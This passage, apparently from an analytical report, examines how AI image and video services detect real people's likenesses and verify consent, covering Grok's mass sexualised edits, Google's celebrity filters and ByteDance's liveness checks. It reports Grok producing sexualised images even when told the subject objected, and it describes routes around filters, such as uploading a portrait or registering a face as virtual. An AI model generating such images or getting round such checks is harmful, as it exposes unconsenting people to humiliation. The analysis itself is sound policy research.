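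The 96.1% figure covers every category of harm in OpenAI's test, from violence to sexual content, so it does not measure the share of unauthorised likenesses that the system catches. Like the checks, the grader may mistake a private person's face for an invented one. It may then count the picture as acceptable, which would exclude it from the total that the checks had to catch.

The card for Images 2.5 is slightly more relevant because it reports results by category. "Fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" fall under "Other", along with religious figures, religious satire, attempts to bypass the safeguards and what OpenAI calls image-based requests. In this category, 1.64% of test prompts led to an unsafe image with the main model, Sunburst, and 1.53% with the related model, Flare. The rate for Images 2.0 was 2.08%, but the differences were not statistically significant.

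These rates are shares of all the prompts, most of which led to a safe picture. If we count only the prompts that the system blocked or that produced an unsafe image, about 6% produced an unsafe image with Sunburst. Sexual deepfakes may be counted under "Sexual", where the rate was 0.52%, but that category presumably also includes pictures of invented people. In neither card does OpenAI give an error rate for recognising real people or say how often the system mistakes an invented character for a real one.

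### How Google's celebrity rule changed

Google's developer documentation is more explicit about identity. When a safety filter blocks a picture, Google Cloud can return a numerical code for the reason. For Gemini's image generation, the "Celebrity" codes are 29310472 for a prompt and 15236754 for a finished image. Another code, 39322892, means the picture contained a person or face although the developer's settings didn't allow any. Google can therefore apply one rule to famous people and another to all people in the same product.

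The model itself can also refuse a request. When it does, it usually replies in text and the software returns the finish code STOP instead of a safety code. A developer who counted only safety codes would therefore underestimate how many requests the service turned down.

Developers also cannot easily see how close a decision was. Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen*, which covers an older family of image models, describes confidence scores for categories such as violence and pornography. There is no such score for celebrities, and Google withholds the scores of some of its more sensitive filters.

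Google's rule on famous people has changed at least once and differs between products.

| Product | Rule on famous people |
|---|---|
| Imagen, settings as of 2 September 2025 | Never allowed |
| Imagen, later settings | Allowed wherever adults are allowed |
| Google's newer image settings | Allowed unless the developer blocks them |
| Veo, Google's video generator | Blocked if photorealistic, with exceptions for approved projects |

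In September 2025, Google Cloud told developers in *Configure Responsible AI safety settings* that no setting would allow celebrities. It later changed the instructions to say that the "adults only" setting included celebrities. The change presumably came before 17 August 2026, when Google planned to shut down all Imagen models, according to a migration guide from Firebase, its platform for app developers.

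The newer image settings include a separate switch for "prominent people". Google's *Enum ProminentPeople.Known*, a reference page for programmers, lists one value that allows them and one that blocks them. If the developer chooses neither, the model may draw them. The general setting for people takes precedence, so an app that blocks all people also blocks celebrities. Google explains "prominent people" only as "celebrities" and doesn't say how famous a person has to be.

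This leaves much of the decision to the companies that build apps on Google's models, so two apps with the same generator can have opposite rules about the same actor. Google also keeps some control, because the Gemini list still has a code for photorealistic pictures of celebrities or children that violate its safety policies. That wording suggests a rule about harm in addition to the switch.

For video, Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines* for Veo still lists the older approach, a filter that rejects photorealistic depictions of prominent people. Google doesn't explain there why it treats video differently, though a convincing video of a politician could plausibly do more damage than a still picture.

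A service also may not enforce its written rules on every kind of request. In September 2025, Gemini refused a written request for a picture of Donald Trump but produced one from an uploaded portrait of him, according to Digital Camera World's *Google's AI refuses to generate deepfakes unless you give it a photo*.

### When the rule depends on consent

Many written policies require consent, which none of these filters can detect. The *Content Policy* of Luma AI, an image and video generation company, prohibits realistic likenesses of real people without their consent. For sexualised content, the consent must be explicit, freely given and documented. A filter can detect that a picture is sexual, but not whether the person shown consented, because any record of consent is kept outside the picture.

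There is a similar gap between OpenAI's written rules and its safeguards. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) told users that they could not edit a picture of any real individual without explicit consent. This would rule out adding a hat to the colleague's photograph without asking her. But the safeguards in the March 2025 addendum concern nudity, violence, hatred and other harmful content, which would not include adding a hat.

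The company's current general rule is narrower. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibits using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". This wording would probably allow an obvious cartoon of the colleague, but it might not allow a realistic picture of her in the hat. To apply the rule automatically, a service would have to judge whether the picture could mislead people and find out whether she had agreed to it. A multimodal model can make a reasonable attempt at judging whether the picture is misleading, but it has no evidence of whether she agreed.

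Some services ask users to state that the people shown have consented. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* describes letting users make videos from photographs of family and friends after such an attestation. Nobody verifies it, so a user who lies gets the same access as one who asked permission. It may still make careless users stop and think, and it gives the service grounds to act against those who lied. Checks that require the depicted person to appear in front of a camera could provide much stronger evidence of consent.

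### Can the monitor recognise anyone?

Multimodal models can recognise at least some famous people. OpenAI used GPT-4 with vision to name faces in its DALL·E 3 tests, but it did not publish how often human reviewers corrected the names. The tests could count only public figures whom the model or the reviewers recognised.

The 4chan study used an AI classifier to sort celebrities from other people. This is easier than naming them, but the classifier still got about one test image in eight wrong. That was accurate enough to estimate how many targets were famous, but it would be a serious problem for a service that used the classifier's results to block people.

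For Images 2.0 and 2.5, OpenAI does not disclose whether the safety monitor can name faces or whether the company trained it to refuse. Developers have good reasons to train a chat assistant to refuse. An assistant that named any stranger in a snapshot would help stalkers, and OpenAI's own usage policies prohibit facial recognition databases built without people's consent. But refusal is learned, so it is weak evidence that the model can't recognise the face. The same underlying model could refuse in a public chat and name people in an internal test.

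Training a model not to identify people from their faces matters if a service relies on that model to decide whether a face is real. If the model always answers "I can't identify people from their faces", its answer doesn't help the service tell an actor or a colleague from a synthetic face. If it refuses only when it recognises someone, the refusal reveals that recognition, which would help the service but defeat much of the purpose of refusing. If it answers that it doesn't know the person, the service learns about as much as it would from a search of a face gallery that finds no match.

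A developer could avoid these problems by training a separate monitor to recognise faces and keeping its answers internal. OpenAI already trains its monitor to reason about content policies. A monitor that could name faces would help enforce an opt-out list, but it would also check the identity of everyone in every uploaded photograph, including people who have never used the service.

The monitor would probably still not recognise the colleague, because most private people have few captioned photographs online for a model to learn from. It might instead read her name from a badge or other text in the picture, but the user can crop that text out.

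The monitor can refuse the request with the empty bottle without the woman's name, because the office photograph is realistic and the instruction is to humiliate the person in it. A request to change her coat is harder to judge, because the picture would look the same whether or not she had agreed to the change.

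## Where have the checks failed?

A service can mistakenly produce a picture of somebody who never agreed to it, or refuse one that shows an invented character or a willing subject. This can happen because the software misjudges whether a face is real or synthetic, misidentifies the person, or cannot take consent into account, or because the company's policy never covered the request. The table sorts the best-documented failures by cause. Some entries involve guesswork, because the companies have said little about what happened inside their systems.

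| Case | Mistake | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grok undresses people in photographs on X | Real people depicted without consent | Policy |
| Grok sexualises photographs after users say the subject objects | Real people depicted without apparent consent | Policy and consent |
| Gemini refuses Donald Trump by name but draws him from an uploaded portrait | Real person depicted despite a refusal | Identity |
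| Google Flow blocks invented characters | Invented characters blocked as real | Probably identity |
| Google Flow blocks users' avatars of themselves | Consenting people blocked | Identity and consent |
| A Google video model blocks a licensed artist | Consenting person blocked | Consent |

Checks have also misjudged whether a face is real or synthetic. ByteDance's, for example, have mistaken virtual characters for real people. But such mistakes played no part in the largest of these failures.

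### Grok on X

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owned the social network X at the time. Users could ask Grok's public account on X to change somebody's photograph, and Grok would post the result where everyone, including the person in the photograph, could see it.

The Independent reports that X introduced a feature for altering photographs on 29 December 2025. Two days later, Musk shared a generated picture of himself in a bikini, and requests multiplied. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times article by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026). Many users asked Grok to undress women in real photographs, and some asked it to undress children.

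On 8 or 9 January (reports differ), X limited the feature to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. On 14 January it announced a block on editing "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis", and PC Gamer's *EU investigating Grok and X over whether it made citizens 'collateral damage'* quotes the company as saying that this applied to subscribers too. Grok's account then ignored most requests for bikinis, but Conger and colleagues found that it still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The block looks more like a filter for particular garments than a judgement about whether the subject was real or had agreed. X also did not apply the new rule to Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual pictures in private.

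### What the counts measured

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok generated on X over 11 days. It counted an image as "sexualised" if it showed a photorealistic person in a sexual position or situation, a person in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, or sexual fluids, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the CCDH, with the help of an AI tool, classified 12,995 of the sampled images as sexualised. That is 65% of the sample, which implies about 3 million images in all. The sampling error is less than one percentage point, but the definition affects the estimate much more because it includes ordinary beach pictures.

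The New York Times estimate was lower. Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 images from the first week of January through two AI models, one to find women and one to flag sexual images, then checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, probably contained sexualised images of women.

The two estimates are closer than they look, because the Times counted only women, and the CCDH's figure for women alone was almost two million. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) separately analyzed more than 20,000 images. It found people in minimal attire in 53% of them and classed 81% of those people as women. If each of those images shows one person, about 43% of all the images analyzed show a woman in minimal attire.

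Neither the CCDH nor the Times established how many of these people were real. The CCDH did not consider the prompts, as Engadget points out, so its total mixes edits of real photographs with pictures that users made from text alone. The Times used models to detect women and sexual content, so its count would have included an invented woman in a bikini. Some of the subjects were certainly real. The CCDH's findings include an image of Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, and a child's "before-school selfie" that a user had turned into a bikini picture. The Times quotes a woman who demanded that a sexualised image of her be deleted because she had never given permission. To estimate what share of the subjects were real, researchers would have to match each image to its request and check for an attached photograph. That estimate would still include Musk's bikini picture, to which he obviously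 had no objection.

Later accounts tend to drop this uncertainty. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) opens with news reports of "millions of sexually explicit deepfakes of real and identifiable individuals". The counts include far milder pictures, and they don't show how many of the subjects are real people. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. The CCDH extrapolated that figure from 101 sexualised images of children in its sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and some pictures of children in swimwear may not meet the legal definition.

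Even if only one in forty of the 1.8 million images showed a real woman who had not agreed, Grok would have made 45,000 such images in nine days. MrDeepFakes, the celebrity deepfake site mentioned earlier, hosted 43,000 sexual videos at its peak in 2023, according to figures that Conger and colleagues cite, though a video takes much more work to make than a still picture. Removal was slow. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still on X, and deleting a post did not delete the image from its direct web address.

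### The Reuters tests

Nine Reuters reporters, six men and three women, tried Grok again after X announced its new rule. They uploaded photographs of themselves and one another fully clothed and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions, but not for full nudity or sex acts. The figures below come from Reuters' text, published in the Irish Examiner as *Grok still produces sexualized images*.

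| Dates (2026) | Prompts | Sexualised images produced | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the first 45 cases, the reporters had warned Grok that the subject was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the pictures to degrade the person. One reporter described a colleague as shy and unwilling to be seen in a bikini, then added that he had suffered abuse as a child. Grok kept producing pictures even after the reporter wrote that the man had seen them and was crying.

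The drop from 82% to 67% may be due to chance. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*, a longer version of the Reuters text, adds that the reporters could not tell whether the model had changed, the policy had changed, or the difference was random. If Grok's behaviour had stayed the same, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. Even that estimate assumes the prompts were independent, although some were follow-ups in the same conversation.

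Across both rounds, 24 prompts produced no sexualised image, but Grok called the request inappropriate in only seven of those cases. In the rest, it gave no answer, returned a generic error message, or drew a different person who appeared to be AI-generated. Swapping in an invented person would satisfy a likeness policy, but Reuters could not always establish why a request had failed, so nobody outside xAI can tell whether these swaps were a safeguard or a malfunction.

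It is unclear which rule Grok broke. X's January announcement covered public posts on X and places "where such content is illegal", but the reporters were using the chatbot. Much of the failure therefore lay in the policy, which left the same tool unrestricted there. But the reporters also told the chatbot directly that the subject did not consent, and in most cases this made no difference.

### Would better face recognition have helped?

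Checking faces against a gallery of famous people would probably have helped very little. It could have identified some of the subjects, but AI Forensics found public figures in only 6% of the images it analysed. Even if every one of those images had shown someone in minimal attire and a perfect filter had blocked them all, images of other people in minimal attire would still have made up 47% of the original total.

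More importantly, the service did not need a name to refuse, just as it would not need one to refuse the picture of the colleague with the empty bottle. In one Reuters prompt, the user supplied a photograph of "my friend's sister", asked Grok to put her in a purple bikini and said they hadn't asked her permission. Grok made the picture. A realistic photograph, an instruction to sexualise the person in it and a statement that she had not agreed are about as much evidence as a service will ever get.

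Reuters also ran identical or nearly identical prompts through ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, and none produced a picture. ChatGPT's answer to one prompt objected to editing someone's image without consent. Llama's answer to another objected to causing distress, especially to a survivor of sexual violence. Both objections were based on what the user had written, so neither system needed to recognise a face.

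But those prompts made it easy to refuse. A user who leaves out the sentence about permission, or who claims to be the sister, gives a service much less reason to refuse, and Reuters does not report how the rivals respond in those cases. The test also shows how little anyone can infer from a photograph and a prompt. The reporters used pictures of themselves and one another, so the subjects had presumably agreed to take part, and their stated objections were fictional. Refusing was still right, because no service had any evidence that they had agreed.

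A broader rule would be to refuse every sexualised edit of an uploaded photograph of a realistic person, whatever the user says about consent. OpenAI's classifier for uploads rarely missed a photorealistic person, so a company could probably enforce most of such a rule with software that existed in early 2025. The rule would also have blocked Musk's picture of himself and a swimwear company's edits of its own models, but that seems a small loss given how badly sexualised edits can humiliate someone.

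Face matching has one plausible use here. The woman who objected to her picture could have given X a photograph of her face, and X could have compared later uploads with it. This would work like an opt-out list of faces, but it would not have prevented the first picture.

Vergnolle traces the failure to the companies' decisions. She cites reporting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and argues that the guardrails "were removed, or never built" for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. She also read X's three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act, the EU law that requires very large platforms to assess the dangers of their services. None assessed Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as low risk.

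### What courts and regulators have done

An Amsterdam court was one of the first to rule on xAI's responsibility. On 26 March 2026, it prohibited xAI and Grok from making or distributing sexual images of people "partially or wholly stripped naked" without their explicit permission (Cyprus Mail, *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI-generated undressing images*, 2026). xAI's lawyers had said that strict safeguards had been in place since 20 January, but the court still had reasonable doubt that these made such images impossible (Tech Policy Press, *Dutch court orders X, Grok to stop AI-generated sexual abuse content*). Reuters' second round of tests, a week after 20 January, gives that doubt some support, although the reporters asked for milder pictures.

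The Dutch order protects people who live in the Netherlands, with a penalty of €100,000 a day up to €10 million. Offlimits (2026), the nonprofit that brought the case, argues that xAI must therefore withdraw the function worldwide, because Grok does not check where the people in the pictures live. The argument is strong because a photograph shows neither where its subject lives nor whether they consented. A company that cannot identify the subject can exclude Dutch residents only by withdrawing the function everywhere.

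Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, found in June that X and xAI had broken federal privacy law. His office had asked whether the companies had "valid consent" to use people's personal information to make deepfakes, according to Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*. Dufresne recommended that they suspend the tool until it had proper safeguards. They declined, and he cannot compel them. They took some measures, but he still considers the companies in breach.

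In Britain, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) has been open since 12 January. On 14 October the regulator narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content, which include intimate image abuse. Ofcom has made no finding yet, but it could fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Like X's January rule, the case does not cover Grok's standalone service. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that the case leaves it out because the Online Safety Act doesn't cover images that a chatbot makes in a one-to-one exchange.

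Data protection law may cover more cases, since it applies to the use of personal data whether or not anyone posts the result. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* describes how European authorities came to treat Grok's pictures as possibly unlawful processing of personal and biometric data, as well as harmful content to moderate. Ireland's Data Protection Commission and Britain's Information Commissioner's Office have opened investigations.

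The European Commission announced its own investigation on 26 January, under the Digital Services Act. Among other things, it is examining whether X sent it a risk assessment before adding Grok's functions to the platform, according to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under Digital Services Act*. The investigation had produced no outcome by 3 December.

An EU ban on nudification tools took effect on 2 December as part of the AI Act. It covers systems that make realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. Many of the bikini pictures in the Grok counts would probably fall outside this definition. Faisal (2026), in *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*, gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide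 turnover. Providers must have adequate technical safeguards before they put a system on the EU market, and Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples. Neither requires a provider to identify the person in a picture. Operators of sites built to undress people don't want to install such safeguards, and nine of the ten most popular sites were still accessible in the EU a day after the ban began, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

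### Invented characters in Google Flow

Users of Flow, Google's video-making tool, complain of the opposite mistake. In *Critical Bug*, a thread on Google's AI developer forum, paying customers describe a filter that rejects their characters with the message "This prompt might violate our policies about generating prominent people." The user who started the thread says the characters were entirely original, and that renaming them, rewording their descriptions and cutting the prompts down to essentials did not help. Another user had made more than 100 videos with one character before new ones began to fail. A third reports a block on a character that Flow itself had generated less than a day earlier.

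These reports come from annoyed customers, and people whose videos worked had no reason to join the thread, so they are decent evidence that this kind of error occurs, but not of how often. Some of the blocks may be intentional. One user objects that Flow won't make videos about historical figures, which could be Google's rule. The thread contains no reply from Google, and a user who contacted the company says it gave no useful help.

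If a character passes a hundred times and then fails, Google may have changed the filter. The first user suspects a stricter setting for matching faces. Google has not said whether Flow compares faces, but if it does, a higher false match rate could have this effect, because the chance of a false match grows with the number of faces in the gallery. The wording of the message suggests that a text filter could be at fault instead, but then rewriting the prompts would probably have made more difference.

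Another participant partly blames the generator, saying that Nano Banana, Google's image model, has a natural bias towards faces like those of prominent people. That would fit the earlier reports of generic prompts producing lookalikes of famous actors. If so, the filter may have correctly detected a resemblance that the character's creator didn't notice. Whether Google should then block the character is a policy question.

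Even a low error rate can ruin a film, because the same character has to pass the filter in every shot. If a filter wrongly blocked 1% of clips at random, about 40% of projects with 50 clips would have at least one clip blocked. Creators could get past random errors by retrying, but one user says retrying never works, which suggests that the filter reacts to something fixed, such as the character's face. If so, most creators would notice no problem, but a few would be unable to finish their films.

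Several people in the thread say Flow also blocked avatars of themselves. One had just made three videos in a row with the same avatar. Another said the avatar failed in Flow but still worked in the Gemini app, and added, "who knew I was a prominent person!" If the same face passes in one Google product and fails in another, the face alone can't explain the block. If these accounts are accurate, the filter correctly treated the users as real people but mistook them for famous ones, and Flow apparently gave them no way to show the face was their own.

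### The licensed artist

The filter probably identified the licensed artist correctly. Xerost, the developer mentioned earlier, is building a service that makes short videos of a celebrity artist, alone or with a customer. The company says that it has a signed agreement with the artist and the artist's agency that covers AI-generated video, and that customers consent to the use of their own photographs. Google's system rejected the artist's photograph before generation started, with a message about "certain prominent individuals", so the developer could not run any tests.

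A forum post can't prove that the licence exists, but the filter would presumably have rejected the photograph either way, because the developer had found no way to submit a licence. More accurate face recognition would make this company's problem worse by blocking the artist more reliably.

Xerost, the developer, asked whether Google applies the filter regardless of a customer's rights, whether a special contract would help, and whether their company could go through a review. The only reply answered none of these questions and referred Xerost to a sales representative or another Google forum. Google lists Veo exceptions for approved projects, but Xerost was using Gemini Omni Flash and still did not know whether it had similar exceptions.

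## Can consent be verified instead of inferred?

A service that can't determine whether the colleague agreed to the new coat could require her to confirm it herself. The service would then refuse every realistic face until somebody supplies evidence of permission, which reverses the usual default. The software would only have to check that the person giving permission is the person in the picture, without working out who she is. That takes one comparison between two faces, so the service needs no database of other people's faces, and false matches don't accumulate as they do in a large search.

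### Matching a live face to a portrait

ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, turned to verification almost as soon as it released its video generator Seedance 2.0 in February 2026. Pan Tianhong, the founder of the media outlet MediaStorm, had uploaded a picture of his face and received a video with a voice nearly identical to his own, though he had supplied no recording. "The AI still knew what voice belonged to that face," he said, according to CGTN (2026). The training data may well have included his videos. ByteDance stopped accepting "real-human-like" photos and videos as references, and two of its apps began requiring users to record their own face and voice before creating an avatar (TechNode, *ByteDance suspends Seedance 2.0 feature that turns facial photos into personal voices*, 2026).

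A few days later, in a note in *Seedance 2.0 Official Launch* (2026), ByteDance set the general rule that anyone who wants to use a real person's portrait needs "identity verification or prior legal authorization".

Documentation from ComfyUI, a program for building image and video workflows, describes the verification. The user uploads a portrait and receives a link from ByteDance. Someone opens the link on a phone or computer and completes a liveness check, a test that a live person is in front of the camera, in under a minute. ByteDance then issues an Asset ID for the picture and a Group ID for the verified person. If the user later uploads another picture with the same Group ID, ByteDance compares the face with the original verification and, if they match, accepts the picture without a new liveness check.

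This is a real improvement for the colleague. A user who wanted to put her in a video would have to send her the link, so she would learn of the plan and could refuse by ignoring the link. If the user took the check instead, their face shouldn't match hers.

That protection depends on ByteDance comparing the live face with the portrait, because a liveness check alone would prove only that somebody was at the camera. A commenter on a ComfyUI blog post asked whether showing their own face to a webcam would unlock a photograph of their grandmother. ComfyUI explicitly mentions a face comparison only for later uploads. APIYI's *Does Seedance 2.0 auto-upload face references to the asset library?*, a help page from a company that resells access to Seedance, states more clearly that the person in the picture must take the check themselves, and that each picture must then pass a "face-consistency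 check".

Even with the comparison, an identical twin could probably pass for the other. A verified twin's Group ID could also unlock photographs of a sibling who never agreed. Lookalikes are a problem even when the check works correctly. If the model in the Forever 21 advertisements had verified her own face and a company had generated the pictures, Ariana Grande would have had the same complaint.

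Group photographs are hard to verify because each check covers only one face. APIYI warns that pictures with several faces may fail, as may blurred pictures and side views. A group picture should fail unless everyone in it has verified, because one person's permission doesn't cover the others.

### How often do liveness checks fail?

A liveness check can accept a forgery or reject a live person, and a supplier can reduce one error by tolerating more of the other. ComfyUI gives the length of ByteDance's check, but neither ComfyUI nor ByteDance's launch announcement gives its error rates, so an outsider cannot tell how reliable a successful check is.

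The number of attempts allowed matters as well as the error rate. If a check accepts 1% of forged videos and attempts succeed or fail independently, the probability that at least one attempt succeeds is about 3% for three attempts and 39% for 50. Limiting attempts therefore helps a lot, with little inconvenience to most honest users. If the check also wrongly rejected 1% of live people at random, only one in a million would fail three times in a row. In practice, someone with a poor camera would tend to fail repeatedly, so the service would need another way to verify them.

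Better video generators make the check harder, because it has to distinguish a live face from a generated one. It helps that the service, unlike with ordinary uploads, decides when the recording takes place and can ask for a fresh one. But a supplier that has tested its check only with fakes held up to a camera doesn't know how it handles forged video that bypasses the camera. In ByteDance's process, one successful forgery could do lasting damage, because the impostor would hold a Group ID tied to the victim's face, and genuine photographs of the victim would then match it.

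### The exemption for invented faces

An invented character can't take a liveness check, so ByteDance needs another way to accept one. ComfyUI calls such a face a "Virtual Portrait". The user uploads it without involving a live person, and ByteDance's server returns an error if it classifies the picture as protected content. According to The Decoder's *Bytedance rolls out Seedance 2.0 to 100+ countries*, approved business customers can also choose from a library of more than 10,000 virtual people.

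Synthetic faces still get blocked. APIYI's *Why Does Seedance 2.0 Block Face Assets?* warns that ByteDance's safety system may classify a highly realistic virtual model as "possibly containing a real person", whichever generator made it. The page doesn't give a figure for how often this happens. APIYI is a reseller, so it isn't an ideal source, but it has little reason to invent a problem with a product it sells.

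The software may not be making a mistake when it blocks a realistic invented face. The Decoder reports that BytePlus, ByteDance's cloud division, does not accept realistic human faces as source material, and APIYI describes the restriction in the same terms. Under that rule, the block is correct. A false alarm would be blocking a face that nobody could take for a photograph, such as an anime character's, which APIYI's customers can upload directly.

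A customer can get a blocked character accepted by registering it as a virtual avatar in an asset library, which takes a little over ten seconds and involves no human review. APIYI adds that registration can't override a finding that the picture shows a real person, so there is evidently some automatic check. Otherwise, registration depends on the customer's word.

The strict process for real people is therefore only as good as the check on the virtual route. Suppose a user who has no permission tries both routes with a photograph. Let v be the chance that the virtual route accepts it and l the chance that a forged liveness check succeeds. If the two are independent, the chance of getting through is

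P = 1 − (1 − v) × (1 − l)

ByteDance has not published its value for v. In the tests described earlier, the detector MAFDNet misclassified 10.3% of the photographs in its own collection as generated. If v were 10.3% and l were 1%, the user would succeed 11.2% of the time. A perfect liveness check would lower that only to 10.3%.

The calculation also leaves out synthetic portraits made from a photograph of the colleague, which would pass even a perfect test of origin. According to Yingtu AI's *Seedance 2.0 Human Face* (2026), a guide on a vendor's blog, BytePlus also has a filter that can block outputs resembling public figures. Such a filter wouldn't help a private person.

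A safer exemption would cover only characters that the service itself generated and has records of. One APIYI page says customers can reuse Seedance output from the previous 30 days as a reference, though the other says to register such faces first.

### Sora's characters and attestations

OpenAI's video app Sora used both recorded permission and attestation. When it launched in September 2025, it was supposed to block videos of all real people except users who had opted in through the cameo feature, according to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025). OpenAI later renamed these recorded likenesses "characters". A character included the user's appearance and voice, and the user decided who else could use it.

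The feature also let public figures opt in. Sora was meant to block them by default but allowed those who had created a character. The developer with the licensed artist had found no equivalent in Google's system. In Sora, the artist could have shown consent by recording a character and giving the developer access.

By March 2026, OpenAI also accepted the attestations mentioned earlier for photographs of family and friends. An attestation proves only that the user ticked a box, and the person in the photograph may never know about it. OpenAI restricted videos made from these photographs more tightly than videos with characters, which makes sense because the evidence of permission is much weaker.

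Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* points out that OpenAI's account of these safeguards includes no outside evaluation. The earlier system card reports that, in tests on sexual content that uses a person's likeness, the checks blocked 98.4% of unsafe videos and allowed 97.6% of acceptable ones. But these results measure how well the software recognises sexual content, and both figures could be 100% even if every user had lied about consent.

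OpenAI closed the app on 26 April 2026, about a month after publishing its account of the safeguards, so neither arrangement is still available there. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave 24 September as the closing date for the developer version. OpenAI also said it would permanently delete users' Sora data, which presumably includes the records of who had allowed whom to use a character. Videos that people downloaded will remain, so anyone who later needs to show that a friend agreed to appear in one will need their own record of that consent.

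### Asking after publication

YouTube's likeness detection searches each video once, after it is uploaded, for the faces of enrolled people and shows them possible matches. They can ask YouTube to remove a video or leave it up. To enrol, a person must be over 18, own or manage a channel, and submit a government ID and a short selfie video. The system resembles Content ID, which YouTube uses to find copies of copyrighted material.

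This lets the person depicted say whether they consented, but only after the video exists, and only if they have enrolled and the software finds the match. It does nothing about copies on other sites, and the colleague with no YouTube channel would get no alerts.

A match doesn't show that a video is fake. YouTube warns that results may include genuine footage, such as clips from a creator's own videos on somebody else's channel. The creator can't get this footage removed under YouTube's privacy rules, but might be able to through a copyright claim. A news report with real footage of a politician should therefore stay up even if the politician wants it removed.

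Satire is a better reason to wait until publication. A politician would rarely agree to appear in a realistic video that mocks them, so requiring permission in advance would let the targets of satire veto it. YouTube considers parody and satire when it reviews a complaint, and Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026) notes that a request doesn't guarantee removal. Reviewers can watch the finished video, and PPC Land's *YouTube's AI face shield now covers every creator 18 and over* reports that YouTube may show them a picture from the complainant's selfie video to help them find the right face.

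The drawback is that a fake video of a candidate can spread while the complaint awaits review. YouTube first offered its likeness detection tool to creators in its partner programme, then to a trial group of officials, journalists and political candidates (YouTube, *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists*). According to TechRadar's *YouTube is rolling out its industry-first likeness detection tool*, it has since begun opening the tool to all adult channel owners. Reviewing complaints afterwards seems a reasonable compromise for political satire, but it would be a poor one for a sexual video of a private person, since the humiliation may begin with the first viewer and satire is seldom a plausible defence.

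### Children and the dead

A child can pass a liveness check without being able to give meaningful permission. A parent could give it instead, but the child's face doesn't show who the parents are, and separated parents may disagree. Besides requiring attestation, OpenAI applied stricter moderation to any image with a child or a young-looking person. Such a rule also catches some adults, as OpenAI's earlier classifier did, but an adult could correct the mistake with an identity document. YouTube's age limit prevents children from enrolling in likeness detection, even though the system scans their faces when they appear in new videos.

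A dead person can't complete a liveness check, so permission has to come from a family or an estate. In October 2025, after Sora users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr., his daughter Bernice King wrote that many of the depictions "were foolishness" and did not count as free speech. OpenAI said that authorised representatives or estate owners could ask it not to use a person's likeness. OpenAI therefore required living people to opt in but left the representatives of dead public figures to opt out. Fortune (2025) found it unclear how OpenAI would decide who counted as a historical figure, or whether families would have to apply case by case.

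Many US states let estates inherit control of a person's likeness, so a famous person's estate may have documents proving that control, but an ordinary grandmother's family usually doesn't. If she has died, the reader who asked about her photograph could never complete ByteDance's process. The rule about "prior legal authorization" might cover the family, but ComfyUI's instructions offer only the liveness check. Refusing such requests would prevent some cruel videos, but it would also stop a grandchild from animating an old portrait for a memorial, a use few relatives would mind.

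### What did the person agree to?

Suppose the colleague takes the liveness check because a friend wants to make a birthday video. The friend now has her Group ID and can use it for an advertisement without contacting her again. ComfyUI describes no step where she sees the planned video or limits its use. She may not even have understood she was giving permission, since banks and employers also send links to identity checks.

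A consent check can't detect pressure. A manager might send the consent link to an employee who doesn't feel able to refuse, or a violent partner might hold the phone during the check. A second confirmation, sent privately some days later, would help some of these people, though not someone whose partner also reads their messages.

The arrangements differ in how much control they give the person shown.

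| Arrangement | What the person does | Limits they can set | How they can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance through ComfyUI | Passes a liveness check | None described | None described |
| Sora characters, now closed | Recorded their face and voice | Who could use the character, and optional stricter rules on content | Revoke access at any time |
| Sora uploads by others, now closed | Nothing | None described | Could report a video |
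| YouTube likeness detection | Submits an ID and a selfie video | Can request removal of particular videos | Leave at any time |

Sora's stricter rules limited embarrassing situations and major changes to a person's appearance. A character's owner could also see every video that included it, even other users' unpublished drafts. This access is a practical substitute for agreeing on every detail beforehand, if the owner has time to review the videos.

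Film production needs more precise terms of consent. A visual effects producer who commented on ComfyUI's blog post argued that an actor's written consent for a particular project should be enough, and asked whether the actor would have to return for every new angle, hat or pair of glasses. Normally the actor would not, because a new picture needs only a face match. But the producer is right about the contract, because it can name the film, the scenes and the fee, and a liveness check records none of these. However, a company that receives a scanned signature can't easily tell whether the actor wrote it.

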